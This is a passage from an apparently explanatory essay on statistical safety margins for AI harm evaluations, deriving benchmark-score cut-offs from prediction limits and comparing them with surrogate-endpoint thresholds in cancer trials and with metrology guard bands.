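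Rodriguez and colleagues concentrated on the cloning task, in which participants had to choose DNA fragments at a computer before assembling them by hand. Of the 77 people with AI models, 60 had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of these as having requested the right ones. But many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Judging by each person's last attempt, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 had used the wrong fragments and another 4 had used the right fragments with the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, of whom 12 did.

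The success rate at the laboratory bench was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of 12 out of 56, or 21%. If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, roughly twice the actual number. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly despite poor advice may also have been better in the laboratory.

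Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle badly written questions better. Such improvements could change the fitted relation. The models in the trial already scored high on biology benchmarks, so a newer model might gain few points on the same tests while removing an obstacle that had stopped almost half of those who requested materials. Its outcome would then lie above the fitted line, and the residuals of the mid-2025 models would not show this in advance.

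The reanalysis does not measure how far above the line that would be. No novices used the 2026 models in the laboratory, and better advice on one task may not help someone complete the whole sequence. An evaluator who relies on mid-2025 anchors for a 2026 model could still ask the new model the questions that participants asked the old ones. If the new model avoids the old models' errors, the evaluator has a specific reason to doubt that it belongs with those anchors. A new trial would be the most direct way to measure how much the better advice helps.

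## From the width of the bound to a cut-off on the cheap score

An evaluator who is satisfied that new models belong with the anchors does not need to calculate a new limit for each one. They can find the highest cheap score at which the chosen upper limit is still below the harm threshold of 36, and pass any model that scores at or below this cut-off.

The fitted line reaches the threshold of 36 at a score of 70. A developer who compared the prediction alone with the threshold, as Vaccaro and colleagues propose, would use 70 as the cut-off, although about half of the models with that score would have outcomes above 36. Every upper limit lies above the line, so it reaches 36 at a lower score. The safety margin is the difference between that score and 70.

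| Rule | Cut-off score | Safety margin | Factor at the cut-off | Model scoring 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted line alone | 70 | 0 | 0 | Passes |
| 95% confidence limit | 61.7 | 8.3 | 1.22 | Passes |
| 95% prediction limit | 54.1 | 15.9 | 2.35 | Passes |
| 95/95 tolerance limit | 41.8 | 28.2 | 4.17 | Fails |

The factor is the number of residual standard deviations that the limit adds to the prediction. At the cut-off, the line still has to rise by factor × s to reach 36, and it rises by the slope for each extra point of cheap score. The margin is therefore

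margin = factor × s / slope.

In the worked example, s / slope is 4.06 / 0.6, or 6.8 points of cheap score. Adding anchors shrinks the margin by lowering the factor, and using a cheap score that tracks the outcome more closely shrinks it by lowering s relative to the slope.

The prediction limit's error rate also bounds how often the cut-off wrongly clears a model. The evaluator wrongly clears a model only if its outcome is above 36 while its limit is below 36. The outcome is then also above the limit, which happens in at most 5% of repetitions. The share of mistakes among clearances alone can be higher, because the 5% is a share of all repetitions, including those in which the evaluator does not clear the model.

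### When no score is low enough

If the cheap score is unrelated to the outcome, the fitted line is flat and the prediction is the same for every model, so a low score is no more reassuring than a high one. The limit is then lowest near the middle of the anchors, and if it is above 36 there, it is above 36 everywhere.

An uncertain slope can have the same effect even when the line is steep. As the score falls, the line falls with it, but the allowance for distance from the anchors' average score grows. Far from the average, this allowance grows by t standard errors of the slope for each point. The limit keeps falling only if the slope is more than t times its own standard error, which is s / √Sxx. Otherwise the limit levels out and starts to rise again. Its lowest value is

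mean y + s × √(1 + 1/n) × √(t² − r²),

where r is the slope divided by its standard error.

With the six invented anchors, r is 6.2 and t is 2.13, so a cut-off exists. With only three anchors, at scores of 20, 45 and 70, and the same line and residual standard deviation, r would be 5.2, but t would be 6.31 because only one degree of freedom would be left. The prediction limit would never fall below 37.6, so no model could pass, even one that scores 20, for which the line predicts an outcome of only 6.

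### What more anchors buy

The next table gives the 95% prediction factor at the anchors' average score and the margins for 95% and 99% prediction limits. The margins assume anchors spread evenly between 20 and 70, with the same line and residual standard deviation as before.

| Number of anchors | 95% factor at the average score | 95% margin | 99% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.29 | No cut-off | No cut-off |
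| 4 | 3.26 | 22.2 | No cut-off |
| 6 | 2.30 | 15.9 | 27.4 |
| 10 | 1.95 | 13.5 | 20.6 |
| 20 | 1.78 | 12.2 | 17.8 |
| Unlimited | 1.645 | 11.1 | 15.7 |

The fourth anchor matters most because the claim is impossible with only three. Going from four anchors to six saves 6.3 points, and going from six to ten saves another 2.4. Four more trials at the price of Active Site's would cost 7.6 million US dollars, though adding models to an existing trial should cost much less. Adding anchors beyond 20 can save only about one more point at the 95% level.

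The last 11.1 points of the margin come from the scatter of individual models around the line. Adding anchors cannot remove them, but a better cheap score could reduce them. With a benchmark that had half the residual scatter and the same slope, six anchors would give a margin of 8.3 points, smaller than the margin from unlimited anchors with the original benchmark. Larger studies would also help if part of the scatter is study noise. With the noise variance of 9 assumed earlier, perfectly precise studies would lower the minimum margin from 11.1 points to 7.5.

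Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% lowers the cut-off by 11.5 points with six anchors, but by only 4.6 with unlimited anchors. The 99% cut-off from six anchors is 42.6, so the invented model fails by a wide margin. It would pass with twelve anchors.

The 95/95 limit gains more from extra anchors than the prediction limit does. With two models at each of the six scores, its cut-off would rise from 41.8 to about 51, and the invented model would just pass. With unlimited anchors, both limits would have a margin of 11.1 points, while the confidence limit's margin would shrink to zero and its cut-off would approach 70.

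### The surrogate threshold effect

Cancer researchers have used a cut-off of this kind for about two decades. To learn early whether a treatment prolongs life, they look at a surrogate, an outcome they can measure sooner, such as how long the cancer takes to grow. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, defined the cut-off as the smallest treatment effect on the surrogate that predicts a nonzero effect on the outcome of interest. They proposed it because R-squared, the usual measure of a surrogate's quality, is hard to interpret.

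Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *The Meta-analytic Framework for the Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set out the construction. The analyst fits a line across earlier trials, relating each treatment's effect on the surrogate to its effect on survival. For a new trial with a given effect on the surrogate, the analyst then calculates a 95% prediction interval for the effect on survival. The threshold is the surrogate effect at which the lower end of that interval is exactly zero:

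predicted effect − 1.96 × √(prediction variance) = 0.

An inability claim uses the upper end of the interval instead of the lower end, and 36 instead of zero.

Copying the cancer formula unchanged would cause two problems. First, its interval is two-sided, so each end is a one-sided 97.5% limit. At that level the cut-off in the invented example is 49.6, and the model that scored 50 narrowly fails. Second, the multiplier of 1.96 assumes a large number of trials. With six anchors the correct multiplier is 2.78, and using 1.96 would raise the cut-off from 49.6 to 55.3 without any new evidence.

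Molenberghs and colleagues distinguish two versions of the threshold. The first measures a surrogate's "potential" validity by treating the line and the scatter as known, as though there had been infinitely many earlier trials. The second measures its "practical" validity by allowing for the limited number of trials. In the worked example, the 95% margin is 11.1 points for the first version and 15.9 for the second. A surrogate can be potentially valid and still be useless in practice, as we saw with the three anchors.

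They also recommend that the threshold lie well within the range of effects seen in earlier trials, and as close as possible to the average. The cut-off of 54.1 meets this condition. If the harm threshold were 60 instead of 36, the prediction cut-off would be about 88, 18 points above the highest anchor. Using it would mean assuming that the line stays straight in a range where nobody has run a study.

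In *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) also had too few trials for their method, with only four in ovarian cancer. They split the two larger trials by treatment centre and obtained 50 units. An AI evaluator could split an uplift study by laboratory in the same way, but every laboratory would be testing the same model, so the extra points would give information about study noise but not about how far different models scatter around the line.

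### A threshold for colorectal cancer

Progression-free survival is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. In *Progression-free survival is a surrogate for survival in advanced colorectal cancer*, Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2007) concluded from ten trials with 3,089 patients that a hazard ratio of 0.77 or lower for this outcome would predict a benefit in overall survival. A 10% reduction in the hazard of progression or death would therefore be too small to predict such a benefit.

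They then tested the line on three more trials of newer drug combinations, with 1,263 patients. The survival results of all three fell inside their 95% prediction intervals.

One of the ten original trials, a study of 148 patients, strongly influenced the line. Its hazard ratios were 0.25 for progression-free survival and 0.30 for overall survival, according to the trial-by-trial results in Burzykowski's *Meta-analysis and validation of surrogate endpoints*. In the other nine trials, the ratios for progression-free survival ran from 0.65 to 1.14. When Buyse and colleagues left out the extreme trial, the correlation between the two treatment effects fell from 0.99 to 0.74.

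Removing the extreme trial affects the threshold less than the correlation. An unweighted line through all ten results, with a 95% prediction interval based on the t distribution, gives a threshold of about 0.74, compared with about 0.69 without that trial. The correlation drops sharply because the remaining trials cover a much narrower range of effects, but the threshold changes little because they scatter around their line about as much as before. An evaluator should therefore judge a cheap score by its cut-off, not by its correlation with the outcome.

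### How such thresholds fared in later trials

Burzykowski, Buyse and colleagues (2008) ran a more demanding test in *Exploring and Validating Surrogate Endpoints in Colorectal Cancer*. They used 18 trials of chemotherapy after colon surgery, with 20,898 patients, to predict survival from disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. The threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.91. They then applied the method to eight comparisons from three Japanese trials of other drugs, some of them in rectal cancer.

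All eight survival results fell within the prediction limits, but the limits were wide. Burzykowski and colleagues warn that a trial relying on disease-free survival would leave substantial uncertainty about the true survival benefit.

Their figures also show that ignoring the noise in the surrogate can give false reassurance. With disease-free survival measured at three years, the threshold was 0.81. Three of the eight comparisons had estimated ratios well past it, between 0.69 and 0.72, but none of the three showed a statistically significant gain in survival. The threshold assumes that the new trial is infinitely large, so it applies to the true effect on the surrogate, not to a noisy estimate of it. When Burzykowski and colleagues accounted for the noise in each new trial, all eight prediction intervals included the possibility of no effect.

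The same trials provide evidence that a better surrogate can reduce the required margin. When disease-free survival was measured after one year, a treatment needed a hazard ratio of 0.61 to predict any gain in five-year survival, compared with 0.77 after two years and 0.81 after three. The number of trials was the same each time, but later measurements tracked survival more closely.

Breast cancer gave a less favourable result. Lux, Böhme and colleagues (2019), in *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis for the predictive value*, fitted a line to 16 trials with 5,324 patients and obtained a threshold of 0.60 for progression-free survival. They used a German health agency's method, which requires a trial's entire 95% interval to be below the threshold. Only one of the 16 trials, BOLERO-2, met that standard, with a ratio of 0.45 and an interval from 0.38 to 0.54. Its survival ratio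 was 0.89, with an interval from 0.73 to 1.10, so the survival gain implied by the threshold was not statistically significant. The survival interval is compatible with a real benefit, so BOLERO-2 does not prove the threshold wrong. But the line was fitted partly to BOLERO-2's own data, and a new trial would be a harder test.

Lux and colleagues also found a case where no cut-off exists. Among the ten trials that included previously treated patients, the correlation was 0.71, almost the same as the 0.72 for all 16 trials, but the upper prediction limit for the survival ratio was above 1 for every possible result on the surrogate.

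The German rule is strict because it allows for the surrogate's noise separately from the noise around the line. If the invented model's score has a standard error of 3 points, the upper end of its two-sided 95% interval is 55.9, which is above the cut-off of 54.1, so the model fails. Adding the same noise to the prediction variance, as Daniels and Hughes did, lowers the cut-off to 52.9, but the score itself is still below that, so the model passes. Lux and colleagues cite simulations in which the German rule reduced false positives but also greatly reduced the chance of recognising a real benefit.

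They mention that analysts could regain some of that chance by using a lower confidence level for the prediction limits. This is tempting because it takes no extra work. Lowering the level from 95% to 90% would reduce the invented margin from 15.9 points to 11.7, almost as large a reduction as unlimited anchors would give at 95%.

Ciani, Buyse and colleagues (2015) returned to advanced colorectal cancer in *Meta-analyses of randomized controlled trials show suboptimal validity of surrogate outcomes*, using 101 trials published between 2003 and 2012. Average R-squared values for the surrogates they studied ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. They concluded that relationships found with earlier treatments might not hold for other classes of drug or for later stages of therapy. A new AI training method could likewise change the relation between benchmark and outcome, and a margin estimated from earlier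 data does not allow for such a change.

They also report a threshold of 0.8 for progression-free survival, which they define as the point where the line itself crosses zero effect on survival. This threshold corresponds to the cut-off of 70 in the worked example and contains no margin, so it is not directly comparable to the 0.77 from 2007, though the two values are close. Anyone comparing published cut-offs has to check which curve produced them.

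Cut-offs from small collections of trials are unstable. *Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer*, which covers patients with only a few secondary tumours, reports a threshold of 0.79 from 18 trials. Leaving out one trial at a time moved the threshold only between 0.75 and 0.82, but in subgroups of three to nine trials it ranged from 0.54 to 0.80.

Leaving out one invented anchor at a time gives prediction cut-offs from 49.8 to 66.8. The cut-off is highest without F, the anchor with the unexpectedly high outcome, and lowest without A or C, which lie exactly on the line. Removing either A or C raises the estimated scatter and loses a degree of freedom, so the model that scored 50 narrowly fails. A developer who relied on this cut-off would have to admit that the result depends on a single study of a harmless model.

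Tests on new trials are rare in some parts of this literature. *A systematic review of meta-analyses assessing the validity of tumour response endpoints* found 14 studies with a formula for predicting survival from tumour shrinkage, but none of the studies it reviewed had tried to validate such a formula on outside data. Where researchers have tested prediction intervals, the intervals have mostly contained the actual results. In *Evaluating surrogates for overall survival in the adjuvant treatment of bladder cancer*, every trial omitted from the fit fell inside its interval, and so did one outside trial. The outside trial had a predicted survival ratio of 0.53 and an actual ratio of 0.38, but its interval ran from 0.34 to 0.83 and would have contained most plausible results.

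### Guard bands in measurement

Engineers who inspect manufactured parts also place a safety margin between a measurement and a limit. A guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, JCGM (2012), calls this margin a guard band. The specification sets the worst permissible value of some property, and the guide calls that value the tolerance limit. This has nothing to do with the statistical tolerance limit above, and its counterpart for an AI model is the harm threshold. The inspector accepts a part only if its measured value is inside a stricter acceptance limit. For an upper limit, the width of the guard band is

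w = tolerance limit − acceptance limit.

A part that measures exactly at the limit has about a 50% chance of violating the specification, and a rule with no guard band accepts it. JCGM calls this rule simple acceptance, or shared risk, because the producer and the customer share the consequences of mistakes. A cut-off of 70 on the cheap score also has no guard band, but the people exposed to the risk have not agreed to share it.

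A common choice is to make w twice the standard uncertainty of the measurement. If the errors are normal, at most 2.3% of parts measured at the acceptance limit then violate the specification. This figure holds only if the inspector knows the uncertainty well. With six anchors and 4 degrees of freedom, a guard band of two standard errors would leave a 5.8% risk. In a JCGM example with little data, a laboratory estimates its measurement error for a banned steroid from ten samples and multiplies it by 1.83, a factor taken from the t distribution.

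A guard band can also protect against the opposite error, which is wrongly declaring that a limit has been exceeded. Police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, using a radar with an uncertainty of 2%, need a reading of about 107 km/h. JCGM calls this guarded rejection. The rule that Gupta and colleagues applied to Amazon's model is also of this kind, because uplift counts as material only when the evidence is strong, but an inability claim needs guarded acceptance.

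Applying both kinds of guard band to the invented anchors leaves a wide range of scores undecided. A model that scores 54.1 or less passes. To show with the same confidence that a model's outcome is above 36, the model would have to score about 93, far beyond any anchor. Between those scores, the anchors support neither conclusion, so failing the cut-off does not prove that a model is dangerous.

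### Safety margins in AI rules and practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers the most capable AI models. It requires companies that sign up to define measurable risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do. They must then decide whether each risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin", and describe the margin in a report to the EU's AI Office.

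The Code requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk and to account for uncertainties such as improvements in capability after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, safeguards that users get around, and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. It does not provide a formula, a confidence level or a minimum size. It also allows companies to express risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical", in which case they cannot apply a numerical margin such as 15.9 points.

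Residual scatter directly measures how accurate similar assessments have been, so a company with enough anchors could use a prediction limit for that part of the margin. It would have to add points to the margin for the other parts. If the company expected better tools to raise the invented model's score by 5 points after release, the score at release could be no higher than 49.1. The model that scored 50 would fail, even though it meets the prediction limit on the day of the test.

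CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose their own acceptable level of risk under the Code but have to set the criteria in advance. A cut-off score suits this requirement because a company can publish the anchors, the type of limit, the confidence level and the resulting score before it tests a new model, so it can't switch from 99% to 95% confidence after a disappointing result. The Code does not require this much detail.

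Published assessments of companies' models have relied more on judgement. METR's 20-hour ceiling for OpenAI's models came partly from a fitted trend in capability over time. OpenAI's precautionary treatment of GPT-5 implied a margin, but OpenAI did not state its width. In these assessments, neither METR nor OpenAI derived a margin from a fitted relation between a cheap score and a measured harm.

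A margin chosen by judgement can be large enough, but an outsider cannot tell whether it covers the scatter among earlier models, covers the weaknesses of the tests or only reflects the company's tolerance for risk. With a calculated margin, an outsider can see at least the allowance for scatter.

### False reassurance against false alarm

JCGM shows the drawback of a guard band with the example of a factory that makes precision resistors. Out of 100 resistors, 90 meet the specification. Inspection with a narrow guard band rejects 9 of the 10 bad resistors, but also 7 of the 90 good ones. The guide calls the chance of accepting a bad part the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. For a given process and measuring system, moving the acceptance limit to lower one risk raises the other.

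For a similar calculation in the invented example, suppose that developers test 100 new models whose scores are evenly spread between 40 and 80, and that the fitted line is exactly right. The table shows the expected results under each cut-off if the true scatter is 4.06, as estimated. The last column shows how many dangerous models would pass if the true scatter were twice as large; six anchors are too few to rule this out.

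| Rule | Models that pass | Harmless models that fail | Dangerous models that pass | Dangerous models that pass if the scatter is double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted line alone | 75 | 6 | 6.8 | 13.3 |
| 95% confidence limit | 54 | 21 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| 95% prediction limit | 35 | 39 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 95/95 tolerance limit | 5 | 70 | Almost 0 | 0.1 |

If the estimated scatter is right, replacing the confidence limit with the prediction limit stops about 21 harmless models for each dangerous one it catches. If the true scatter is twice the estimate, it stops only about 4. Moving from the prediction limit to the 95/95 limit stops more than 500 harmless models for each dangerous one if the estimate is right, and about 16 if the true scatter is double.

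These trade-offs favour the prediction limit over the confidence limit for most serious harms. A false alarm does limited damage, because the developer can add safeguards or pay for a study of the model itself. After false reassurance, the developer releases a dangerous model without doing either. The 95/95 limit is harder to justify unless the harm is severe or there is independent reason to suspect that the anchors understate the scatter.

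An evaluator can also derive the confidence level from the costs. Suppose that clearing a dangerous model is R times as bad as stopping a harmless one. Clearing a model with probability p of exceeding the threshold is worthwhile only if p × R is less than 1 − p, so that

p < 1 / (1 + R).

With a vague prior, the prediction limit gives this probability. A 95% limit is then right for someone who thinks false reassurance is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and a 99% limit for someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad.

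For a harm such as a human-made epidemic, a ratio of about 1,000 does not seem excessive, and it would require a 99.9% limit. With six anchors, t is then 7.17, which is more than the 6.2 standard errors separating the slope from zero. The limit never falls below 37, so there is no cut-off. Twelve anchors, two at each score with the same line and scatter, would allow a cut-off of 40.7, but this would depend on errors following a normal curve out to one case in a thousand, and twelve studies are too few to check that.
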